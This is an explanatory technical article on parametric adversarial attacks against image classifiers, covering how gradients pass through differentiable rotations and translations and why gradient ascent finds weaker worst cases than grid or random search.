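# Gradient ascent through differentiable image transforms: how parametric adversarial attacks work and why they miss the worst case

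## What is a parametric attack, and why search for one with gradients?

A parametric adversarial attack is an attempt to make an image classifier err by rotating, shifting, bending or recolouring a picture. The attacker chooses the numbers that define the change instead of editing pixels individually. For example, an attacker who may rotate a photograph by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically chooses an angle and two shifts, looking for the values that increase the classifier's error the most.

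The classifier here is a neural network that takes in a picture as a long list of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network as a chain of layers of simple arithmetic. The last layer holds one number per label, and the label with the largest number is the answer. The network's behavior depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, which are set by training. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

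To lower the loss in small steps, a training program needs the gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the network forward on the picture, storing the intermediate results, then working backward from the loss and multiplying slopes together by the chain rule of calculus. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that computing the whole gradient takes less than six times as much computation as one run of the function, and typically two or three times, however many inputs there are. The same backward pass can also give the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel of the picture, which ordinary training rarely needs but an attacker can use.

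### From pixel noise to transformations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that raised its error. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused it no errors. Random guessing is very unlikely to find such changes, so attackers turned to optimisation.

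Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a reason why small changes to an image can fool a network. If every pixel moves slightly in the direction that raises the loss, the small effects add up, and the total can grow with the number of pixels, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. Their fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, raising or lowering each pixel by a fixed amount ε according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. With ε at 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

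Attacks on pixels usually come with a bound, for instance that no pixel may change by more than ε. The bound stands in for "looks the same to a person". Two pictures that differ by very little at every pixel do look alike, but pictures can also look alike when their pixel values differ a great deal. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example, a shift by one pixel. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same stripes even though every pixel flips between 0 and 1, the largest change that pixel values permit.

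Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how large a transformation is. Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Manitest* that once a shape on a black background no longer overlaps its original position, moving it further or rotating it does not increase the distance.

A parametric attack drops the bound on pixels and puts a bound on the transformation. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and L for the loss. T(x; p) is the picture after a transformation with parameters p, and P is the allowed set, the range from which the attacker may take p. The attacker then wants to solve

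$$\max_{p \in P} \; L\big(f(T(x; p)),\, y\big).$$

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for rotations and translations, so p is an angle and two shifts. Pixel noise fits the same formula if T(x; p) = x + p, with one parameter for every pixel value. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, that makes 3,072 parameters instead of three.

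### Where the idea came from

Fawzi and Frossard wanted to measure invariance, meaning how far one can transform a picture before the classifier changes its answer, rather than to attack a classifier. Their method, Manitest, lays a grid over the transformation parameters and searches outward from the untouched picture until the label changes. It measures the size of a transformation as the length of the shortest path to it through the set of transformed pictures, adding up the small pixel changes along the way. This avoids the problem with plain pixel distance. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a three-layer network that got 77% of the test pictures right. For pictures of average invariance or less, the combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changed the label was hardly perceptible.

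The gradients came from separate work that same year on improving classifiers. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network component that learns to straighten, crop or rescale its input. On rotated digits, a network with this component had an error of 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for a similar network without it. Training the component requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformation parameters, so the researchers made the image resampling differentiable. Jaderberg and colleagues note that any parametric transformation will work if it is differentiable in its parameters.

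To turn this into an attack, the attacker only has to freeze the weights and adjust the transformation parameters to raise the loss rather than lower it. Several groups published such attacks within a few months. In November 2017, *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, which uses gradients to search the set of transformed images for the nearest change of label. In December, Engstrom and colleagues presented an attack that reused the spatial transformer code directly. In January 2018, Xiao and colleagues optimised a flow field, which gives every pixel its own displacement.

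Not all recent parametric attacks search with gradients. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attack vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, by warping pictures as if they were printed on wrinkled cloth. They search with a genetic algorithm, which makes new parameter settings from the best ones so far. They chose it because the objective is non-convex and partly random, which makes it hard for gradient methods, and because their attacker cannot see the model's gradients. The second reason alone would rule out gradient ascent, so their choice is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

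### Climbing the loss

Suppose the attacker does have the network. Call the transformed picture x′, with pixels x′₁, x′₂ and so on. The slope of the loss with respect to one transformation parameter pⱼ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i} \cdot \frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial p_j}.$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the parameter is a sum over pixels, in which each pixel contributes the product of two factors. The first is the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel, which backpropagation through the classifier computes. The second is the rate at which the pixel changes with the parameter, which depends on the transformation and the picture.

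Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness in the first and falls by 1 per unit in the second. Suppose also that rotating the picture one more degree brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.3. The loss then rises by 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.5 per degree, so the attacker should rotate further.

Gradient ascent repeats this with small steps and stays inside the allowed set:

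```
p ← random point of P
repeat N times:
    x' ← T(x; p)                              # transform the picture
    g  ← gradient of L(f(x'), y) w.r.t. p     # one backward pass
    p  ← p + step · g                         # move uphill
    p  ← point of P nearest to p              # project back into P
return p
```

The last line of the loop is the projection, and it gives the method its full name, projected gradient ascent. When the allowed set is a plain range for each parameter, projection just means clipping: an angle of 33 degrees goes back to 30. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the same loop the standard attack on pixels, with the noise in the role of p and the sign of the gradient in place of the gradient itself. (They call it projected gradient *descent*, on the negative of the loss.)

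### The case for gradients

Two simpler methods serve as baselines for gradient ascent. Grid search tries every point on a regular grid over the allowed set, while worst-of-k tries k random points from the set. Each method keeps the point with the highest loss. Both can be run using the model's outputs on the transformed images, without access to its internals.

Each parameter added to a grid search multiplies the number of points to test. Engstrom and colleagues use 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which makes a feasible 775 runs of the classifier per picture. Adding a scale factor with ten values raises that to 7,750. A grid with ten values for each of the six parameters of a general affine transformation (shifts, rotation, scaling and skew) has a million points, and a grid over pixel noise is infeasible. Gradient steps avoid this multiplication because one backward pass covers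 all the parameters together. A harder problem may take more steps, but the number of steps doesn't have to multiply with each new parameter.

Kanbak and colleagues measured this by comparing ManiFool with the grid-based Manitest on 1,000 MNIST digits. Both look for the smallest transformation that changes the label, so finding a smaller one means a better search.

| Transformation | Parameters | ManiFool, time | Manitest, time | ManiFool, size found | Manitest, size found |
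|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| Rotation and translation | 3 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Scaling and translation | 3 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| All three | 4 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s | 1.26 | 1.25 |

With two parameters, using gradients saves almost no time and finds transformations about 9% larger than necessary. With three or more, it is roughly six to ten times faster, but the transformations are still slightly larger than necessary. Manitest takes no longer with four parameters than with three, presumably because it stops at the first label change and the extra parameter brings one closer. These results are averages over small images of digits with one small network, so they are a better guide to the general trade-off between speed and accuracy than to its size on photographs.

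The other reason to use gradients was their success on pixel noise. Maximising a neural network's loss is a non-concave problem, so the loss can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may end on a poor one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent from 100,000 random points within the noise bound for each of several pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended on many distinct local maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss, with no extreme outliers. If nearly all the peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one a run reaches. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where no run had ended.

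The case for using gradients is weaker for transformations than for pixels, although it was natural to expect them to work as well. On pixels, gradients were the only serious option, because random noise barely works and a grid search is impossible. With only three parameters, an angle and two shifts, random sampling and grid search both take little compute. The finding that different peaks of the loss are about equally high was also observed when thousands of pixel values could change independently, and no theorem extends it to these three parameters.

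### Finding an error and finding the worst case

A gradient gives the slope only at one point. Suppose the loss for a picture has a low peak at a rotation of 5 degrees, where the classifier is still right, and a higher one at −22 degrees, where it is badly wrong. A climb that starts at 2 degrees goes up to 5 and stays there however many steps it takes, because every small step from the top leads down. A new random start might reach the higher peak if it falls in that peak's basin, the set of starting points from which the climb leads there. Engstrom and colleagues say the method carries "no guarantees for global optimality", and it did badly in their experiments on rotations and translations.

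How much that matters depends on the purpose of the search. An attacker usually needs only one p that produces a wrong label. Someone who wants to certify a classifier, or to report how robust it is, needs the worst case, which is the p in the allowed set with the highest loss. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, which must provide a provable guarantee, from testing or attack, which looks for counterexamples.

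Cross-entropy connects the goal of raising the loss to the goal of fooling the classifier. If the loss is below 0.69, the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier must be right. With ten labels, a loss above 2.3 means the correct label has less than a tenth of the probability, so another label must rank higher and the classifier is wrong. Between those values, the classifier can be right or wrong. If the highest loss over all allowed transformations is below 0.69, then none of them fools the classifier on that picture. A local maximum below 0.69 doesn't prove this, because another allowed transformation may have a higher loss.

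When a search fails, an attacker can try again, but an evaluator counts the picture as safe, so each adversarial image it missed pushes the reported accuracy above the true worst-case figure. Training against attacks has the same problem. The scheme of Mądry and colleagues adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the worst case, but a weak search finds a milder case, and the weights are adjusted for that instead. With only two or three parameters, a fine grid can serve as the reference for measuring how much a gradient search misses, although it can also miss a narrow peak between two of its points.

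## How does a gradient pass through a rotation or translation?

To increase the loss by gradient ascent, an attacker needs to know how fast each pixel of the transformed picture changes with the angle or shift. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, and the simplest program for rotating it copies numbers from one place in the grid to another. If the angle changes slightly, an output pixel either copies the same number as before or jumps to a neighboring number. The pixel's rate of change is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

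The spatial transformer of Jaderberg and colleagues removes the jumps by defining a brightness at every position in the picture, including positions between pixels. Its small "localisation" network computes the transformation parameters from the picture, its grid generator turns them into a list of positions, and its sampler reads a value at each position. An attacker sets the parameters directly, without the localisation network, so the gradient only has to pass through the sampler and the grid generator.

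### Where each output pixel comes from

To rotate a picture, the spatial transformer works backward. For each output pixel, it computes which position in the input the pixel comes from, so every output pixel gets exactly one value. If it moved each input pixel to its new place instead, the pixels would rarely land exactly on the output grid, and some output pixels would receive no value. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) also works backward and gives this as its reason.

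Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the picture, with u running to the right and v running down. Engstrom and colleagues rotate the picture by θ about its centre and then shift it. Call the shifts s (to the right) and t (down). With these axes, a positive θ turns the picture clockwise on the screen. To find where the output pixel at (u, v) comes from, undo the shift and then the rotation:

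$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u - s \\ v - t \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 2 by 2 matrix is the inverse rotation matrix, and (a, b) is the source position. With a rotation of 10 degrees and no shift, the output pixel 10 places to the right of the centre comes from (9.85, −1.74), slightly above its own row, because the picture turns clockwise. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) use the same matrix in *Certified geometric robustness* to prove that no rotation within a range can change a network's answer.

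Units and signs are easy to get wrong. Jaderberg and colleagues let coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, so a 3-pixel shift in a picture 32 pixels wide becomes 3/16, or about 0.19. In those units, a plain rotation matrix also distorts any picture that isn't square, because one unit across and one unit down are different lengths. Signs vary between papers too. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) train a network to choose where to place an adversarial patch, a small pattern that causes errors. They add the displacement to the source position instead of subtracting it, so a positive value moves the content left.

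### Reading a value between pixels

The source position usually falls between pixels, and bilinear sampling fills in a value from the four nearest ones. Write U with subscripts m and n for the brightness of the input pixel in column m and row n. The value at (a, b) is

$$S(a,b) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} U_{mn}\,\max(0,\,1-|a-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|b-n|).$$

The sum runs over the whole picture, but any pixel at least one column or one row away has weight zero. That leaves at most four pixels, whose weights add up to 1. The operation is fast because a program only needs to look up those four. For a colour picture, the program repeats the calculation with the same weights for red, green and blue.

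Suppose the four neighbours have brightness 0.2 at (0, 0), 0.8 at (1, 0), 0.4 at (0, 1) and 0.6 at (1, 1), and the source position is (0.25, 0.5). The position is a quarter of the way across and halfway down, so the two left pixels have weight 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 each and the two right pixels 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 each. The sampled value is

0.375 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.4.

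Now move the source position slightly to the right. The weights of the two right pixels grow and those of the two left pixels shrink, at a steady rate. Jaderberg and colleagues write the horizontal slope as

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} U_{mn}\,\max(0,\,1-|b-n|)\times\begin{cases} +1 & \text{if column } m \text{ is just right of } a\\ -1 & \text{if column } m \text{ is just left of } a\\ 0 & \text{if it is a pixel or more away.}\end{cases}$$

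The vertical slope has the same form with rows and columns exchanged. In the example, brightness rises by 0.6 from left to right along the upper row and by 0.2 along the lower row. The position is halfway between the rows, so the horizontal slope is the average of the two, 0.4 per pixel. From top to bottom, brightness rises by 0.2 in the left column and falls by 0.2 in the right column. The left column has three times the weight of the right, so the vertical slope is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1 per pixel. As a check on the horizontal slope, sampling at (0.35, 0.5) gives 0.44, which is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 more than before.

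Both slopes consist entirely of differences between neighbouring pixels (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*). Where the four neighbours are equal, the slopes are zero, even if the picture changes a few pixels away. The slopes also change abruptly when the source position crosses a row or column of pixels, and exactly on that row or column the program has to pick a value by convention. In an untransformed picture every source position is in this situation, which is a small practical reason for starting gradient ascent from a random angle and shift.

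### From a moving position to a turning picture

The sampler supplies the slope of a pixel's value with respect to its source position. The remaining step is to find how the source position moves when the angle changes. Differentiating the formulas for a and b with respect to θ gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta} = b, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial\theta} = -a.$$

By the chain rule, the value of the output pixel changes with the angle at the rate

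$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta} = b\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} - a\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b}.$$

Before the picture is rotated or shifted, (a, b) equals (u, v), and the rate is v times the horizontal slope minus u times the vertical slope. Measuring angles in the opposite direction flips its sign. The rate is per radian, so dividing by 57.3 gives the rate per degree.

If the four neighbours from the example are at the centre of the picture, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.175 per radian, or 0.003 per degree. If the same four brightness values appear 12 pixels lower, the source position is (0.25, 12.5) and the rate is 12.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 4.975 per radian, or 0.087 per degree. The local pattern is identical, but the rate is 28 times higher because a rotation moves outer pixels further. At the edge of a picture 299 pixels wide, a rotation of one degree moves a pixel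 by about 2.6 pixels.

Pixels far from the centre therefore tend to dominate the slope for the angle, but only where there is contrast. The plain black margins of an MNIST digit contribute nothing. The brightness also has to vary along the circle on which a rotation moves each pixel. If it varies only with distance from the centre, the picture looks the same after it turns.

The same method works for any transformation with a differentiable formula for the source position. Cohen and colleagues list the inverse maps for scaling and shearing alongside those for rotation and translation. The slopes in the last column follow from the chain rule, where D<sub>a</sub> and D<sub>b</sub> are the horizontal and vertical slopes of the sampled value.

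| Parameter, acting alone | Source position of output pixel (u, v) | Slope of the pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation θ | (u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ) | b D<sub>a</sub> − a D<sub>b</sub> |
| Shift s to the right | (u − s, v) | −D<sub>a</sub> |
| Shift t down | (u, v − t) | −D<sub>b</sub> |
| Scale λ | (u/λ, v/λ) | −(a D<sub>a</sub> + b D<sub>b</sub>)/λ |
| Horizontal shear m | (u − mv, v) | −v D<sub>a</sub> |

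### From thousands of pixels to one number

The sum over pixels from the chain rule now has both of its factors. With cᵢ for the classifier's slope (the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i), it becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_i c_i\left(b_i\,\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial a_i} - a_i\,\frac{\partial S_i}{\partial b_i}\right).$$

For a colour picture, the sum also runs over the three colours. The derivatives for the shifts are similar sums that use the same cᵢ and sampling slopes, so an extra parameter adds little work.

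This calculation is for a picture in which only two pixels matter, both with the four neighbours from the example. The rotation angle is zero, and the picture has moved a quarter of a pixel left and half a pixel up.

| | Source position | Classifier's slope cᵢ | Adds to ∂L/∂θ (per radian) | Adds to ∂L/∂s (per pixel) | Adds to ∂L/∂t (per pixel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner pixel | (0.25, 0.5) | 2 | 0.35 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
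| Outer pixel | (0.25, 12.5) | −0.5 | −2.49 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | −2.14 | −0.6 | −0.15 |

The loss is four times as sensitive to the inner pixel as to the outer one, and the inner pixel determines the direction of both shifts, though the outer pixel still determines the direction of the rotation. To raise the loss, the attacker should turn the picture anticlockwise and move it further left and up.

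The sum also loses information, because it reduces thousands of pixel slopes to three numbers and contributions of opposite sign cancel. The loss may be very sensitive to individual pixels while the slope for the angle is close to zero, because turning one part of the picture clockwise would raise the loss, but so would turning another part anticlockwise. Pixel noise and flow fields avoid this cancellation because noise can change each pixel independently and a flow field can move each one independently.

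The same calculation works when the loss doesn't come from a classifier. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) attack a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. A network finds the four corners of the runway, a geometric solver turns them into a position, and the loss is the position error in metres. Its slope with respect to the camera's roll angle is a product of five factors, one for each stage, with the rotation derivative at the end of the chain. The standard solver provides no derivatives, so Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with a differentiable one. Given the true corners, the two solvers had almost the same median error (69.6 and 69.9 metres). Given the corners that the network predicted, the differentiable solver did somewhat worse (238 metres against 201). The estimated position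 can still jump in a way that no derivative captures, because the system keeps only the most confident detection and a small rotation can make it switch to another.

### How far to step

The gradient in the example is −2.14 per radian for the angle and −0.6 per pixel for the horizontal shift. An attacker who adds this gradient to the parameters with a step size of 1 would turn the picture by 2.14 radians, or about 122 degrees. If the program measured angles in degrees, the same slope would be −0.037 per degree, and the same step size would turn the picture by 0.037 degrees. The picture, classifier and loss are the same in both cases, so the step has to account for the units.

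The usual remedy is to measure each parameter as a fraction of its limit. With limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels, the slopes become −0.037 × 30 ≈ −1.12 for the angle, −1.8 for the horizontal shift and −0.45 for the vertical shift, which are comparable in size. A step size of 0.01 then turns the picture by 0.34 degrees and moves it 0.054 pixels left and 0.014 pixels up.

Alternatively, the attacker can use only the sign of each slope, as in the standard attack on pixels. In the example, a sign step of 1% of each limit is 0.3 degrees of rotation and 0.03 pixels of shift both horizontally and vertically, even though the loss is four times as sensitive to the horizontal shift as to the vertical one. Because sign steps ignore how steep the slopes are, they keep their size on flat stretches of the loss, where raw gradient steps shrink to almost nothing. They also don't get shorter near a peak,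 so the search keeps jumping back and forth over the top. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, use sign steps, with one step size for the parameters of an affine transformation and another for a flow field. Theau and Ducoffe use APGD, a form of projected gradient ascent that adjusts its own step size.

Step size and number of steps together determine how far a run can travel. Engstrom and colleagues take 200 steps of 0.01 times each parameter's range. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, follow them with steps of 0.03 pixels for each shift and 0.3 degrees for the angle, 1% of their limits of 3 pixels and 30 degrees. But they take only 5 steps, because they repeat the search for every picture throughout training. With sign steps, 200 steps of 0.3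 degrees could cross the whole range from −30 to 30 degrees, whereas 5 steps could change the angle by at most 1.5 degrees, so the shorter run mostly tests angles and shifts near its random starting point.

At every step the program should apply the updated parameters to the original picture, as Sun and colleagues do, rather than to the picture from the previous step. Each resampling blurs the picture a little, and after 200 rounds the accumulated blur could fool the classifier by itself.

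### Staying inside the allowed set

An angle clipped to 30 degrees can stay there while the shifts keep changing, and it can move back inward as soon as its slope changes sign.

Li and Ji avoid clipping by passing the patch's coordinates through tanh, a smooth S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1, so the coordinates stay inside the picture. But the curve flattens towards its ends, which shrinks the gradient. When the output is at half its limit, the slope is 75% of its value in the middle, and at 99% of the limit it is 2%. Tanh would therefore be a poor choice for a rotation attack if the loss is highest at the largest allowed angle. Li and Ji divide their network's output by 3,000 before applying tanh, which keeps moderate outputs away from the flat ends.

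Clipping keeps the parameters within their limits, but those limits may still allow unreasonable transforms. Sun and colleagues replace the angle and two shifts with the six entries of a general affine matrix, and let each entry differ from its value in the untransformed picture by up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 1.0 on CIFAR-10. In a rotation, a single angle determines four of those entries. Separate limits let the four vary independently, so the allowed transforms include stretching and skewing. A limit of 1.0 even allows the matrix whose entries are all zero. Every output pixel then comes from the centre of the picture, and the result is a square of one colour that no classifier could be expected to recognise. Sun and colleagues control the strength of the attack through the number of steps, and in practice the short search keeps the pictures recognisable, but the true worst case within these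 limits would be a poor measure of robustness.

### What fills the corners

Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, and shifting it leaves empty strips. Engstrom et al. and Yang et al. fill these gaps with black. Theau and Ducoffe reflect the picture at its border to avoid adding artificial black edges.

The fill also affects the gradient. Well outside the picture, all four neighbours are black, so the sampling slopes are zero and those pixels contribute nothing. At the border, bright pixels next to the black fill create an edge that wasn't in the photograph. If the border pixels have brightness 0.8, the slope across this edge is 0.8 per pixel. One degree of rotation then changes the sampled value by about 0.17 at a point 12 pixels along from the middle of a side, twice as much as for the outer pixel in the earlier example. If the classifier responds to the border pixels, part of the slope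 for the angle can come from this edge rather than the photograph.

Black corners replace the parts of a picture that move out of view, and the classifier might fail because those parts are missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put each photograph on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation could push any of it out of view, and trained new classifiers on the enlarged pictures. Against a grid search, the standard CIFAR-10 classifier got 6.6% of the pictures right with the canvas and 2.8% without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was lower with the canvas, at 15.4% compared with 31.4%, so cropping can't be the main cause.

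The choice of fill still matters, since a classifier trained with black fill did much worse when tested with reflected fill, and vice versa. An attack that uses a different fill from training is partly testing how the classifier reacts to unfamiliar borders. A classifier trained with a random choice between the two fills roughly matched the better of the two separate classifiers.

### Which point to keep

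It is better for gradient ascent to return the best parameters found along the way than those from its last step, as the simplest version does. Fixed steps can overshoot a peak, so the last point may be lower than an earlier one. Keeping the best parameters takes almost no extra computation, since the program already runs the classifier at every step. It also makes the comparison with grid search and worst-of-k fairer, since they do the same.

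"Best" can mean the highest loss or a wrong label, and these can differ. Suppose that at one step the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 30% and another label 35%. It is wrong, with a loss of 1.20. At a later step, it gives the correct label 25% and nine other labels about 8% each. The loss has risen to 1.39, but the classifier is now right. An attacker who keeps only the point with the highest loss would record a failure, despite having already found a transformation that works. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their grid search by looking for the highest loss among the transformations that the classifier gets wrong, and a gradient search can do the same with the points it visits.

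## Does gradient ascent find the worst rotation and translation?

Gradient ascent usually doesn't find the worst rotation and translation. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with a grid search and with picking the worst of 10 random transforms. On ordinary classifiers, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by at most a third as much as the grid search did. On photographs, it lowered accuracy about as much as a single random rotation and translation.

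### The comparison

The classifiers were a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks, a deeper and very common design, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacks could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet.

Gradient ascent took 200 steps from a random start. The 775-point grid had rotations 2 degrees apart and horizontal and vertical shifts 1.5 pixels apart (12 pixels on ImageNet).

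Engstrom and colleagues repeated the comparison on networks trained in different ways. The "no cropping" networks were trained without the random crops that are standard for photographs, so their training included fewer off-centre pictures. The "pixel noise" networks were trained on adversarial pixel noise. The "augmented" networks were trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, either from the allowed set (30°) or from a wider one (40°). The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

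| Dataset | Training | Untouched | One random point | Gradient ascent | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| | Pixel noise | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| | Augmented, 30° | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| | Augmented, 40° | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
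| | No cropping | 90.3 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| | Pixel noise | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| | Augmented, 30° | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| | Augmented, 40° | 88.8 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| | No cropping | 70.8 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| | Augmented, 30° | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| | Augmented, 40° | 66.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |

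On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the grid cut accuracy from 92.6% to 2.8%. Worst-of-10 removed 81% as much accuracy as the grid, and gradient ascent removed 33% as much. These shares were 63% and 29% on ImageNet, and 35% and 27% on MNIST. Worst-of-10 beat gradient ascent on all thirteen networks.

The gap is widest for the MNIST network trained on pixel noise. An evaluator who relied on gradient ascent would report that the network gets 81.2% of digits right under the worst rotation and shift, but the grid shows that the true figure is at most 1.2%.

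Part of the difficulty is that the angle and the shifts often have to be right together. On the standard MNIST network, accuracy was 89.8% under a grid search over shifts alone, 71.0% under one over angles alone, and 26.0% under the full grid. Even if no digit failed under both of the smaller grids, they would account for only 39 of the 74 points of error, so the network misclassifies more than a third of the digits only when they are both rotated and shifted. On CIFAR-10, however, rotation alone lowered accuracy to 24.7%.

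### One random draw does as well on photographs

Gradient ascent starts at a random point, so its result should fairly be compared with the accuracy at a random point. On the standard ImageNet network, 200 steps lowered accuracy only from 63.4% to 63.1%. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was higher after gradient ascent (62.7%) than at a single random point (60.9%).

Overshooting is a likelier cause of the CIFAR-10 figure than local maxima or chance, but the published numbers can't confirm it. Local maxima can't easily explain the figure because a run that gets stuck on a low peak still ends at a higher loss than it started. It should therefore cause at least as many errors as its starting point, apart from the occasional case in which a higher loss comes with a correct label. Chance isn't a good explanation either. If both figures come from the full 10,000 test images, luck in the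 random draws would typically produce a difference of 0.7 points or less, and the actual difference is 1.8 points.

Gradient ascent did help on other networks. On the standard MNIST network, it left accuracy 14 points lower than one random draw did. The largest gain over a random draw was 25 points, on the CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel noise, where gradient ascent came within 14 points of worst-of-10. So the gradients carry useful information about rotations and shifts, but how much depends heavily on the network.

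Gradient ascent lowered the accuracy of the two augmented ImageNet networks by 2.5 and 1.4 points compared with a randomly drawn transform. Comparing with untouched pictures instead would hide this drop, because the networks trained on transformed pictures and classify those more accurately than untouched ones. They scored 66.1% under gradient ascent, and 66.0% and 66.2% on untouched pictures.

Worst-of-10 does well on CIFAR-10 because many pictures have a lot of transformations that fool the network. If 20% of the allowed transformations fool it on a given picture, ten random draws will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 2% do, the probability is 18%. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points that fooled the network on each picture and found that most pictures had only a few, though a sizeable minority had 20% or more. On MNIST that minority was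 about one digit in ten, which fits the large gap between accuracy under worst-of-10 (73.3%) and under the grid (26.0%).

### What each attack costs

Gradient ascent also took far more computation than the random search that outperformed it. Baydin and colleagues estimate that a gradient typically takes as much computation as two or three forward passes (plain runs of the classifier), so 200 steps are equivalent to about 400 to 600 forward passes.

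| Attack | Cost per picture, in forward passes | Accuracy removed, standard CIFAR-10 network | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 72.5 points | Outputs only |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | about 400–600 | 29.9 points | Weights and gradients |
| Grid, 775 points | 775 | 89.8 points | Outputs only |

Gradient ascent used 40 to 60 times as much computation as worst-of-10 but reduced accuracy by less than half as much. It used between half and three quarters as much computation as the whole grid. Gradient ascent compares even worse with both methods in running time, because a graphics processor can evaluate many grid points or random draws at once but must run gradient steps one after another.

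These compute requirements are for three parameters. The ranking could reverse for a richer set of transformations, but that isn't a reason to use gradients to find the worst rotation and translation.

### The shape of the loss

Engstrom and colleagues argue that gradient ascent misses the worst case because of the shape of the loss landscape. They plotted the cross-entropy loss against the angle and the horizontal shift and found many separate peaks, a lot of them low. On MNIST they found fewer peaks but large flat regions, where a gradient search has little slope to follow.

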